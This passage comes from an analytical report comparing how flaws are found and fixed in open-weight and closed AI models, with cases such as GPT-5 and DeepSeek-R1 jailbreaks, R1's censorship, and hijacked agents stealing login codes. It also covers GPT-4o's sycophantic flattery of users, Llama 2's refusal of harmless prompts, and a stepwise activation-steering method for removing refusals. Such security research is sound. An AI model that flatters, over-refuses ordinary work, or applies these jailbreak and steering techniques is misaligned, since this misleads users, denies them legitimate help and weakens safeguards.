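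According to SC Media, at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its release and to have obtained detailed instructions for making explosives. OpenAI had said that its staff and outside specialists tested the model for about 5,000 hours before launch. SecureWorld's *GPT-5 Under the Microscope* (2025) dates the results from two companies that tested GPT-5, NeuralTrust and SplxAI, to 8 August. NeuralTrust used a jailbreak technique it already had, while SplxAI ran more than 1,000 hostile prompts. Both companies had a commercial reason to publish quickly.

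Outsiders also found flaws in gpt-oss-20b quickly. By the time OpenAI's contest closed, three weeks after the release, contestants had found flaws including the one that Ye and Cui developed into their work on role confusion. In *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More*, Lin, Lu and colleagues reported several other kinds of failure, which they found using a systematic jailbreak search tool.

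On these dates, flaws appear to have been found faster in the closed model, in one day against up to three weeks for gpt-oss. But the comparison is unfair to gpt-oss, because contestants had no reason to publish before the deadline and OpenAI had asked for new and subtle problems, which take longer to find than a way to make a model give a recipe for explosives. The threat most specific to open weights was already known at launch, when OpenAI warned in the model card that attackers could fine-tune the refusals away.

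The models also attracted different kinds of attention. Prize money gave contestants a reason to test gpt-oss-20b, but a security company gets more publicity from breaking a flagship product. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz titled his review *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* because GPT-5 had come out while he was still collecting reactions to gpt-oss. He also found the open models hard to judge because people have to configure them correctly. A tester may therefore blame the model for a faulty installation, which is less likely when everyone uses the developer's own service.

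OpenAI also trained the models differently. GPT-5 used a new method called safe completion, which aims for the most helpful answer that is still safe instead of simply choosing between answering and refusing. The models weren't equally capable either. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open models still trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so most comparisons of this kind have the same problem.

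Ye and Cui's attack allows a better comparison because it tests the same weakness in both families. It worked much more often on gpt-oss than on three GPT-5 models. They found it in the open model first, which supports the many-eyes argument. But they used prompts, which don't require open weights, and they found it in a contest with prizes that OpenAI could also have offered for GPT-5.

### Would paid or structured access have been enough?

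When considering only how flaws are found, it helps to call a flaw shallow, in Raymond's word, if prompts can expose it, and deep if exposing it takes gradients, activations, retraining or control over how the model runs. A shallow flaw can still take a long time to find, as CrowdStrike's example suggests.

Outsiders can sometimes find a deep flaw without downloading the weights. A developer can offer structured access, which lets approved researchers do some of these things on the developer's servers. The table applies this to the main findings from the earlier sections.

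| Finding | Would a paid account have exposed it? | What deeper access added |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks of R1 | Yes | Little |
| R1's political censorship | Yes | Proof that it didn't come from a server filter |
| Insecure code after political phrases | Yes | The same proof |
| Role confusion in gpt-oss | Yes | An explanation of why the attack worked |
| Removal of safeguards by fine-tuning | Yes, where the company sold fine-tuning | A test with no company able to screen the data |
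| Emergent misalignment | Yes, through paid fine-tuning | More evidence about its causes |
| Nonsense strings that transfer between models | Probably not in 2023 | Gradients to guide the search |
| Control of refusal by one internal direction | No | The ability to read and change activations |
| Censorship in Perplexity's compressed model | Only in part | A comparison with the uncompressed copy |

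Researchers could have discovered six of the nine flaws with only a paid account. The nine aren't a random sample, and researchers may have tried prompts first because prompting takes little effort. But this suggests that open weights helped more with explaining flaws than with noticing them.

Structured access could in principle have covered the other three, since a company can calculate gradients for a researcher, let them read and change activations, or run two copies of a model side by side. It is less clear that companies would have agreed to do this. Arditi and colleagues might have had to negotiate with four companies. DeepSeek would have had little reason to approve an audit of its political censorship, and approving one might have got it into trouble in China.

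Asking for permission also takes time. Zou and colleagues published an attack on Llama 2 nine days after Meta released it, and Rager and Bau published their audit of R1 11 days after its release. Neither team had to write a proposal or wait for a contract. Other people could repeat the work on the same weights, whether or not the developer liked the result. These advantages of open weights are largest when the developer doesn't want outside scrutiny.

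Structured access can be faster when the developer cooperates, because testers can start before release. The British institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its launch, when the public could not have tested the model even if OpenAI had planned to publish the weights. Developers can also limit what researchers keep, so an experiment on refusals doesn't leave thousands of people with an uncensored copy of the model.

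### Counting discoveries that began on open models

Supporters of open weights can reply that this comparison credits discoveries to the wrong side. Zou and colleagues developed their nonsense strings mainly on Vicuna, then used them against GPT-4, which was about four months old. A table of first reports would list this as a flaw that outsiders found in a closed model, although the researchers could hardly have done the work without an open model.

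The reply is correct about the accounting. A fairer record would note which model researchers used to find each flaw as well as which models had it. Some of the benefit of open weights would then appear as faster discovery in closed models, so comparing the two groups' average discovery times would understate that benefit. If open models sped up discovery everywhere, the two groups could even have the same average while both improved.

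Closed models would also deserve credit for some flaws found in open ones. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment mainly in GPT-4o, and other researchers then reproduced it in open models. NeuralTrust had developed its technique before GPT-5 came out, so it could try it on the new model.

The reply is also a better argument for having some open models than for releasing the weights of every new one. Vicuna was far less capable than GPT-4 but good enough for developing attacks on it. Once researchers have several suitable open models, another one adds less to what they can learn about closed systems. It adds more if its flaws depend on a capability or training method that the existing open models don't have, as could have been true of R1's visible reasoning.

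## Can a flaw in released weights be repaired?

A developer can correct a flaw in new copies of a model, but it can't replace the copies people have already downloaded. Open weights let outsiders repair a model themselves, even if the developer doesn't want them to. Two companies retrained R1 to remove its political censorship, and both repairs mostly worked. It is much less clear how many people switched to the repaired versions.

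### How a closed developer makes a repair

The developer of a closed model first tries to reproduce a reported flaw. It can often reduce the harm quickly by changing a filter or the system prompt, the standing instructions it adds to every conversation. A more lasting repair means returning to an earlier version of the model or training a new one. After testing the repair, the company switches its servers to the new version, and its app's users get it automatically.

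OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update, about five days after its release began, shows how quickly a developer can replace a flawed model that it hosts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough user feedback and internal data to know that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

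OpenAI's own tests had missed the problem. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later suspected that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The public exposed the problem in a weekend, which supports the many-eyes argument, but the model was closed.

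Central control also spread the flaw quickly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and OpenAI needed only two days to put the faulty version on its servers. The repair was unusually easy because a better version already existed. If every earlier version has the same flaw, as with the weakness to long conversations that Cisco found, the company can't fix it by restoring one of them.

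Businesses that build on closed models don't always get a repair immediately either. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered three dated versions of GPT-4o side by side. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the shutdown date for the first version of GPT-5 as 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release. A flaw in that version could persist until then unless OpenAI adds a filter or shuts the version down early.

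Once a company retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can check a repair by running the same experiment on the old and new versions. Anyone who keeps a copy of a flawed open-weight model can still compare it with the repaired version.

### What an open-weight developer can do

The developer of an open-weight model can reproduce a flaw and train a correction, but then it has to publish the new weights as a separate download. Each company using the old version has to notice the new one and test it. A company that has fine-tuned or compressed the old weights has to do that work again on the new ones.

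The developer can also ask websites such as Hugging Face to remove the flawed version. Bengio and colleagues think removal is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. But removal doesn't affect existing copies, and anyone who has one can upload it somewhere else.

Companies that host open models for paying customers can respond to flaws much as closed developers can, by putting a filter around the model or swapping in corrected weights for all their customers at once. After Rager and colleagues found censorship in the compressed version of R1 1776, Perplexity fixed its own service within seven weeks of the model's release. The fix did not change the copies that people had downloaded and compressed at home, and it isn't known how many of those had the same problem.

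Another option is a guard model, a separate model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. Meta has published guard models for use with Llama since 2023. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies text according to a written policy its user supplies. A company can therefore respond to a new jailbreak by rewriting the policy, without retraining either model.

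Guard models have serious limits as a repair. Someone who wants harmful help can run the main model without the guard. Attackers who can download the guard can also use its gradients to search for inputs it fails to block. Anthropic's classifiers held out for days against hundreds of people, but they ran on servers where nobody outside could inspect them. Guard models are also poorly suited to correcting state-aligned framing, because blocking a one-sided answer doesn't supply the missing facts.

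### Two repairs of DeepSeek-R1

TBPN Digest's *Perplexity open-sources r1-1776, a uncensored DeepSeek r1 variant* (2025) dates Perplexity's release of the repaired model to 18 February 2025, 29 days after DeepSeek published R1. Nobody outside DeepSeek could have made the repair if R1 had been a closed model.

Naseh and colleagues describe how Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and used them to retrain R1. Perplexity then tested the retrained model with more than 1,000 questions on sensitive subjects, and people and AI judges checked whether its answers were evasive or overly sanitised. Perplexity reported in *R1 1776* that the model was fully uncensored and did as well as R1 on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

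Outsiders partly confirmed this. Naseh and colleagues sent R1 1776 the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored, and it censored none of them. They used Perplexity's own service, where Rager and colleagues had found censorship. The results may differ because the two teams tested different sizes of the model, or because Naseh and colleagues ran their test after the fix.

However, two AI judges rated R1 1776's answers less accurate than the original R1's more often than not. Naseh and colleagues had them compare the two models' answers to 600 of the questions, after getting the original R1 to answer by starting its reasoning for it. GPT-4.1 preferred the original R1's answer 58% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 preferred it 62.5% of the time. In one example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy.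 GPT-4.1 judged both claims false and preferred the original R1's answer, which said that he had only signed the manifesto.

With 600 questions, chance alone is unlikely to produce gaps this large. But AI judges can get facts wrong or favour a certain style, and the researchers were comparing Perplexity's model with their own method. The result suggests that retraining made R1 somewhat less accurate on these subjects, but doesn't show how many errors it added. A model that confidently invents details about a dissident may mislead users more than one that refuses to discuss him.

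Microsoft made a second repaired version of R1, called MAI-DS-R1. In the announcement, Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues say they retrained R1 on about 350,000 examples about blocked topics and 110,000 meant to make it refuse harmful requests. In a test of 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3%, compared with 99.1% for R1 1776 and about 45% for R1. An AI judge inside Microsoft also rated its answers higher than those of R1 1776, and the team thought R1 1776's answers relied too much on templates.

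MAI-DS-R1 also produced harmful content less than half as often as the other two models on 320 test requests. Asked for a romance scam script, R1 and R1 1776 both wrote one under an educational disclaimer, while MAI-DS-R1 refused. It also refused to print the lyrics of a Billy Joel song, citing copyright. Microsoft had removed some refusals and added others. Most users would probably welcome these changes, but they mean that whoever repairs a model also decides what it should refuse. Microsoft ran all these tests itself.

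Weights can also be changed without retraining. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes an approach that finds the parameters most associated with R1's censorship and removes them by editing or compressing the model. The resulting models reportedly answered political questions and kept most of their test scores. In Rager and colleagues' experiment, however, compression brought censorship back. People who compress a model therefore need to test it again, even if they only wanted to make it cheaper to run.

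### Changing refusals while the model runs

Retraining a model of R1's size is too expensive for most university laboratories. Engineers at Multiverse Computing tried a cheaper method that leaves the weights alone and changes the model's activations as it generates text (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025, *Refusal Steering*). They tested it mainly on Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba that refused 92% of their questions about Chinese politics. They counted state-aligned framing as a refusal.

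Their method builds on Arditi and colleagues' way of switching off refusal, but they wanted to remove only the political refusals and keep those that protect people:

1. They gave the model 1,497 politically sensitive prompts and 3,712 others, and had gpt-oss-20b judge how strongly it refused each one.
2. They recorded the model's activations just before it began each answer. The difference between the average for refused prompts and the average for answered ones gave them a direction associated with refusal.
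3. They adjusted this direction to give less weight to features that vary a lot among ordinary prompts, since these say little about refusal.
4. While the model was writing, they pushed its activations a small distance away from refusal in 16 of its layers.

In each layer, the last step replaces the activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *αsv*

where *v* is the direction, *s* adjusts for the typical size of activations in that layer, and *α* sets the strength. A negative *α* reduces refusals, and the best version used −0.15.

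| Model | Political questions refused | Harmful requests refused | Engineering test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters, unchanged | 92% | 99% | 76.9 |
| Same model, simpler version of the method | 33% | 81% | 72.6 |
| Same model, best version | 24% | 99% | 67.7 |
| 4 billion parameters, standard, unchanged | 89% | 99% | 61.6 |
| Same model, steered | 33% | 55% | 61.2 |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning, unchanged | 81% | 98% | 66.8 |
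| Same model, steered | 35% | 78% | 66.2 |

The best version did what the engineers wanted on the large model, but its score on a difficult engineering test fell by nine points. Its scores on mathematics, programming and health questions changed much less. The engineers had wanted the model to refuse 30% to 40% of the political questions, because some involved inciting insurrection or other serious crimes. It ended up refusing only 24%, so it may have answered some questions that they thought it could reasonably refuse.

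On the small models, the method also removed many of the refusals that protect people. García-Ferrero and colleagues think that small models represent all refusals in much the same way, so it is hard to remove one kind without the others.

The 99% figure for harmful requests may be partly luck. It comes from 100 requests, and it is the best result from eight versions of the method that the engineers tried on the large model. The other seven kept between 81% and 92% of these refusals. The engineers also didn't check whether the model's answers were true, only whether it answered, which is an important omission given what Naseh and colleagues found in R1 1776.

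The method can also increase refusals. With a positive *α*, the model refused up to 72% of questions about world politics, compared with 25% normally, while its refusals of ordinary requests rose only modestly. A host could use this to add censorship without changing the published weights, and its customers would have trouble telling where the censorship came from.

### Do people switch to repaired versions?

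Nobody seems to have measured how quickly people switch from flawed weights to repaired ones. The closest evidence is download data, which doesn't show how many people use a model or what they used before.

R1 1776 did find users. Its Hugging Face page recorded 57,030 downloads in one month and listed 12 compressed versions and 11 further fine-tuned ones. It was also one of 285 fine-tuned models based on R1, so people looking for a better R1 had many options. It is impossible to calculate what share switched without knowing how many people kept using the original.

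Third parties can repair a model without promising to maintain it. Microsoft hadn't planned to keep improving its version, MAI-DS-R1, with new data, according to a summary published as Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1-FP8*. The model also became unavailable on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models hosted by many companies. According to OpenRouter's *Microsoft AI* listing, no company had offered MAI-DS-R1 there since 12 December 2025. People could still download and run the weights, but users who depended on the hosted copy had to find another host or another model.

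Ordinary software gives some idea of how slowly people upgrade. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) looked at downloads of Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, after its developers had fixed critical security flaws in version 3.9.0. Versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most of the newer ones. The researchers caution that this isn't rigorous proof of slow adoption. If anything, people have more reason to put off replacing a model than a library, because new weights can change answers unrelated to the flaw.

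Derivatives add further delays. Someone may fine-tune a model for medical questions, and someone else may then compress that version to run on a laptop. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face were of models at least two such steps from the original. For a repair to reach the laptop user, both people have to redo their work. If each had an independent 50% chance of doing that, the repair would have a 25% chance of reaching the user. The new round of fine-tuning could also accidentally weaken the repair, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss this kind of damage.

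Some people deliberately choose less safe versions. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed appeared after OpenAI released it.

### When would the open model's users be safe sooner?

In a hypothetical case, an open and a closed model have the same flaw, and most users want it fixed. Outsiders find the flaw after 4 days in the open model and after 30 days in the closed one. The open model's developer publishes corrected weights on day 30, 15 days before the closed model's developer has a repair ready.

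Half of the open model's remaining users switch every 60 days. At that rate, it takes 60 × log₂ 10, or about 200 days, for 90% of users to switch. If exposure ends once 90% of users have the repair, the open model's exposure time is 230 days and the closed model's is 46 days, even though outsiders found the flaw sooner in the open model and its developer finished the repair first.

| Invented case | Model | Discovery | Report | Repair | Uptake | Exposure time |
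|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users switch slowly | Open | 4 | 1 | 25 | 200 | 230 days |
| | Closed | 30 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 46 days |
| Closed developer is slow | Open | 4 | 1 | 25 | 200 | 230 days |
| | Closed | 30 | 5 | 90 | 1 | 126 days |
| Hosts switch their customers | Open | 4 | 1 | 25 | 10 | 40 days |
| | Closed | 30 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 46 days |

The result reverses if a few hosting companies serve nearly all of the open model's users and switch them to the repaired version within 10 days. Making the closed developer much slower isn't enough to reverse it. With the original numbers, the open model is repaired on day 30 and the closed model's exposure ends on day 46, so the open model comes out ahead only if 90% of its users switch in less than 16 days.

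The result also reverses if the closed developer never repairs the flaw. This could realistically happen with political censorship, since the developer may have trained the model to behave that way. Users of a closed model would then be exposed for as long as they used it, while users of an open model could switch to a retrained version such as R1 1776. Changing these numbers doesn't help the open model when the flaw is a jailbreak that helps people build weapons, because the remaining 10% may include the people who want to misuse the model.

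### Preventing flaws before release

If nobody can recall a released model, it makes sense to leave out the most dangerous abilities from the start. One way is to remove text about dangerous subjects from the training data, so that the model never learns what an attacker would later want to extract.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering out text related to biological threats for some of them. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject but left their performance on unrelated tests about the same. The filtered models were also substantially resistant to relearning the missing knowledge, through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text. Casper put the limit for methods applied after pre-training at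 a couple of hundred steps.

Neil Rathi and Alec Radford found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that removing individual tokens from training data did less damage to useful knowledge than removing whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering worked better as models got larger. An ordinary model would have needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to match their largest filtered models on medicine.

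The other approach, tamper-resistant training, tries to protect safeguards that the developer adds later. The developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack fails. Rishub Tamirisa, Bhrugu Bharathi and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. But Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the attack, such as a different random starting point, could defeat them. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that critics find such methods too weak or too damaging to useful abilities, but think it is far too early to dismiss the methods.

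Data filtering has the better evidence so far, but it only deals with dangerous knowledge. It wouldn't prevent sycophancy, and filtering out text about Tiananmen Square would make R1's censorship worse. Developers also have to choose what to filter before pre-training begins, so filtering can't repair a model they have already released. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. A closed developer could block documents containing such information or limit what the model can search for, but people who run the weights themselves can give the model any text they like.

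## Did developers change later releases after outside findings?

Developers have sometimes fixed flaws that outsiders complained about. The clearest example is Llama 3, which refused noticeably fewer harmless requests than Llama 2. Meta said it had heard about the problem from outside developers. The record on jailbreaks and political censorship is worse. A jailbreak written for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, and an updated version of R1 fully answered only one of 50 sensitive questions in Chinese.

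### What would count as evidence

Developers usually change the training data, training methods and model size all at once, and any of these could remove a flaw by accident, so a better successor doesn't prove that outsiders had any influence. A convincing case needs the same test on the old and new models, a change in the result too large to be chance, and a statement from the developer that links the change to the finding.

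Testers have to use the same questions because different ones can give very different scores. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, enlarged its set of questions about Chinese politics in late 2025 and warned readers not to compare the new scores with those it had published that September.

A developer's claim of improvement needs independent testing. Anthropic reported that Claude 3 refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, but *OR-Bench* (2024), an independent test of such refusals, found that it still refused more than other models did.

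Repeating a published test can also mislead if the developer trained the successor on the published questions, because the new model may pass but still show the flaw when the questions are worded differently. It is therefore best to repeat the old questions and add new ones of the same kind.

"No change" should mean that someone repeated the original test on the later release and got about the same result. If people have only run a different test on the later release, there is no evidence either way, and it would be unfair to count this as a failure to fix the problem.

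### Llama's needless refusals

In August 2023, the month after Meta released Llama 2, Röttger and colleagues published *XSTest*, a set of safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones. Several leading models refused many of these prompts. The researchers concluded that the models reacted to particular words and paid too little attention to what the user was asking, a problem they called lexical overfitting. One of the two versions of Llama 2 they tested wouldn't explain how to blow up a balloon and claimed the question was "not meaningful", while the other answered it readily.

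Röttger and colleagues also found that developers could change this behaviour with a system prompt, but not consistently enough to make a model both safe and helpful. A lasting fix would probably need new training.

*Llama We Doing This Again*, an early review of Llama 2, pointed out that overly strict safety measures in an open model could also reduce safety overall. If the official version keeps refusing ordinary questions, people with no harmful purpose have a reason to look for one without safeguards.

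Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024. The company wrote in *Responsible AI* that developers had told it Llama 2 sometimes refused innocuous prompts. Meta wanted the model to answer "How do I kill a computer program?" but not the same question about a neighbour. It therefore trained Llama 3 on good responses to similarly worded prompts like these, and reported that the new model was significantly less likely to refuse by mistake.

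Meta credited developers in general and didn't mention Röttger and colleagues there. Its explanation is close to theirs, so their work may have helped, but Meta could have reached the same conclusion from customer complaints. Either way, people outside the company noticed the flaw and Meta acted on what they told it.

Meta measured the drop in needless refusals from earlier Llama models to Llama 3 using its own unpublished questions, which outsiders couldn't check. *OR-Bench* tested the models independently and found a notable reduction, closely matching Meta's report. Results from the same test had contradicted Anthropic's claim about Claude 3, so they didn't always support what developers reported.

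*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a later study, found the same trend with different questions. It tested whether models refused harmless tasks when asked to answer as a person from a particular social group. False refusals dropped substantially from earlier to later Llama models and also fell in newer versions of Qwen, but they rose in Google's Gemma. The 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 wrongly refused about 13% of the prompts that asked it to judge whether a text was offensive, while the first Gemma models had refused few. Since false refusals didn't automatically fall as models improved, it is more likely that Meta's effort caused the drop in Llama.

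Llama models improved after Llama 2 but still refused many harmless prompts. *FalseReject* (2025) used another set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, and the largest version of Llama 3.1 complied with only 56% of them. A much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, complied with 78%, and DeepSeek-R1 with 88%. Because the prompts were new, the result doesn't contradict the improvement since Llama 2.

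This is good evidence that wide use leads to repairs, but weaker evidence for open weights, because developers needed only ordinary prompts to notice the refusals. Anthropic's next model, Claude 3.5, also refused far fewer harmless requests than Claude 3, according to *OR-Bench*, although Anthropic had never published the weights.

Findings about jailbreaks and fine-tuning don't seem to have had a similar effect on Llama. Lermen and colleagues cheaply removed most refusals from the largest Llama 2 model in October 2023, and Volkov did the same to a Llama 3 model of equal size in July 2024. Fine-tuning methods had improved in between, so the two tests aren't directly comparable, but Llama 3's safeguards clearly weren't strong enough to offset that improvement.

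Meta updated its separate guard model, Llama Guard. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) announced the new version alongside the largest Llama 3.1 model, but Llama Guard protects only those who choose to run it.

It is less clear how Llama's resistance to jailbreak prompts changed. Zou and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Cisco later tested Llama 3.1, but they used different attacks and requests, so their figures can't show whether the later model was weaker.

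### DeepSeek's updates became more censored in Chinese

DeepSeek released its first major update to R1, called R1-0528, on 28 May 2025. By then outsiders had been reporting R1's political censorship for four months.

The non-profit SpeechMap.ai asked several models the same 50 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects in Chinese, English and Finnish. An AI model classified each answer as complete, evasive or refused. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports the results for the questions in Chinese.

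| Model | Released | Complete answers in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 52% (26 of 50) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 30% (15 of 50) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 2% (1 of 50) |

Chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 15 complete answers to one. The drop from V3 to R1 is less certain with only 50 questions, but it is in the same direction. SpeechMap also found that V3-0324, a March 2025 update to V3, was more evasive than the original.

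The style of the answers also changed. The original R1 had often tried to match the depth of a Western model's answer while leaving out certain facts or avoiding certain words. R1-0528 mostly gave short answers that read like government statements, such as that Tibet is an inalienable part of China. It did this even on some subjects with little connection to China. When asked in English about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University, it gave a detailed reply, but in Chinese its answer was only that China doesn't comment on US domestic affairs.

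In English, R1-0528 was slightly more open than R1, so someone who tested only in English would have concluded that DeepSeek had improved the model a little.

China Media Project suspects that pressure from the Chinese government caused the change. DeepSeek's chief executive met Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 came out and attended a symposium chaired by Xi Jinping in February. By the end of that month, 72 local governments were adapting DeepSeek's models for their own services. The timing supports this suspicion only circumstantially, and China Media Project cites no statement from DeepSeek about why its answers changed.

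The difference between R1 and R1-0528 probably came from later stages of training. China Media Project says that DeepSeek built both models on V3, so they shared the same pre-training. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* includes DeepSeek's description of V3's pre-training data as ordinary web pages and e-books. That data may explain some of the bias they share, but it can't easily explain why one gave 15 complete answers and the other gave one.

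CAISI also found, using its own questions, that the R1-0528 update made the censorship worse. It measured how often a model agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. In December 2025 it called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, and it had also tested the original R1.

DeepSeek may have slightly loosened the restrictions later that year. CAISI had already tested V3.1, released in August 2025, when it described R1-0528 that way. According to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models, but these figures come from CAISI's smaller, earlier set of questions. Quelle and colleagues found that DeepSeek's V4 models were still reluctant to criticise China in July 2026,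 but had no R1 results for comparison.

### DeepSeek's safeguards against attack

CAISI's main study of DeepSeek compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models. CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself, so DeepSeek's own filters did not affect the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the findings, which CAISI released on 30 September 2025.

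Cisco reported jailbreaking R1 four months before DeepSeek released the R1-0528 update. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models CAISI tested, but it still answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. If R1-0528 also had the best score of the three on this test, the original R1 answered at least 94%, and the update lowered the rate by at most six percentage points.

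CAISI also tested whether hidden instructions could hijack agents, using the kind of attack that Gray Swan's contestants had used, indirect prompt injection. Agents built on R1-0528 followed such instructions 12 times as often as those built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Ticong reports that the original R1 tried to send an attacker the user's two-factor security codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models.

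DeepSeek's newer models were not reliably safer than its older ones. V3.1 was less secure than R1-0528, even though it came out three months later and was the best DeepSeek model in the study at most other tasks.

The US government had a political interest in this result, which is a reason to treat the figures with some caution. CAISI did the study under President Trump's AI plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof that "American AI dominates". However, Cisco's earlier test of R1 and FAR.AI's later work also found very weak resistance to jailbreaks.

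DeepSeek had released all three models before CAISI's study appeared, so they can't show how the company responded to it. V4 Pro, released in 2026, was the first good opportunity to find out. CAISI (2026) evaluated it that April, but the published results cover only its abilities and cost and don't show whether DeepSeek had made its models harder to hijack or jailbreak.

In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused every harmful request when researchers asked directly, but that a public jailbreak that had worked on V3.2 still succeeded in every domain. DeepSeek had evidently trained the model to refuse, but the training failed against an attack already on social media. The researchers concluded that any updates to the safeguards had failed to address a publicly known weakness. It isn't known whether anyone had reported the jailbreak to DeepSeek.

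Ticong mentions another attempt to improve R1, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei made with Zhejiang University. Huawei says it blocks nearly all common threats and resists jailbreaks better. Like the versions from Perplexity and Microsoft, it shows that open weights let others modify a model, but not whether DeepSeek learned from the findings.

### Fewer refusals and more official framing in Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen models have the most detailed record of change across releases. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (August 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues reported how four generations of Qwen models, all of which accept both images and text, described politically sensitive images.

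The researchers collected 200 images on subjects such as Xinjiang, Taiwan, Hong Kong's 2019 protests and the events of 1989. For each image, they listed the main facts a faithful answer should include. Of the images, 155 showed subjects with a record of censorship, and the other 45 showed officially acceptable ones, such as the standard portrait of Mao.

They tested nine open-weight models, seven from China and two from elsewhere, in Chinese and English. Each model did four kinds of task:

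- It described each of the 200 images, which gave 10,800 answers across all the models.
- It described images of 52 subjects, such as people, places and events, which gave 2,808 answers.
- It introduced the same 52 subjects by name, without seeing a picture, which gave another 2,808.
- It described 14 famous images in seven versions, from the original down to a bare silhouette, which gave 5,292.

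They ran every test three times, which produced 21,708 answers. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each judged every answer independently. The judges recorded refusals and state-aligned framing separately, so a model could score badly on one and well on the other. An answer counted as state-aligned if it promoted the government's account over the documented facts. For example, some models described the line of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a military parade.

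Across all nine models, 10.9% of answers contained state-aligned framing and 4.1% were refusals. Framing was more common in Chinese (16.0%) than in English (5.9%), and this held for every model. The rate was highest, at 36.5%, when the researchers named a subject without showing a picture. A search for typical refusal phrases would have caught only 4.6% of the framed answers.

With Claude as the judge, the Chinese models framed 12.9% of their answers, about three times the 4.0% for Mistral's Pixtral and Meta's Llama 3.2. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, they did so only 1.6 times as often. The gap was much larger for images of censored subjects than for acceptable ones, which suggests the Chinese models weren't just worse at describing pictures.

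The next table shows results for the four Qwen generations, with 2,412 answers from each. The last column gives a rough estimate of the framing expected if answers had become longer but nothing else had changed.

| Model | Released | Refusals | State-aligned framing | Median length, in characters | Framing expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 | 4.8% (starting point) |
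| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 | 17.7% |

Framing rose with every generation, to almost seven times its original rate. Refusals fell by about half overall, despite a rise in the last generation. Yang and colleagues conclude that censorship has moved from something users can see to something they can't.

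The figures show that framing increased, but mostly not by replacing refusals. Refusals fell by 4.4 percentage points, while framing rose by 28.2. Even if every lost refusal had become a framed answer, that would explain less than a sixth of the rise, so most of the new framing must have appeared in answers to questions that the oldest model hadn't refused.

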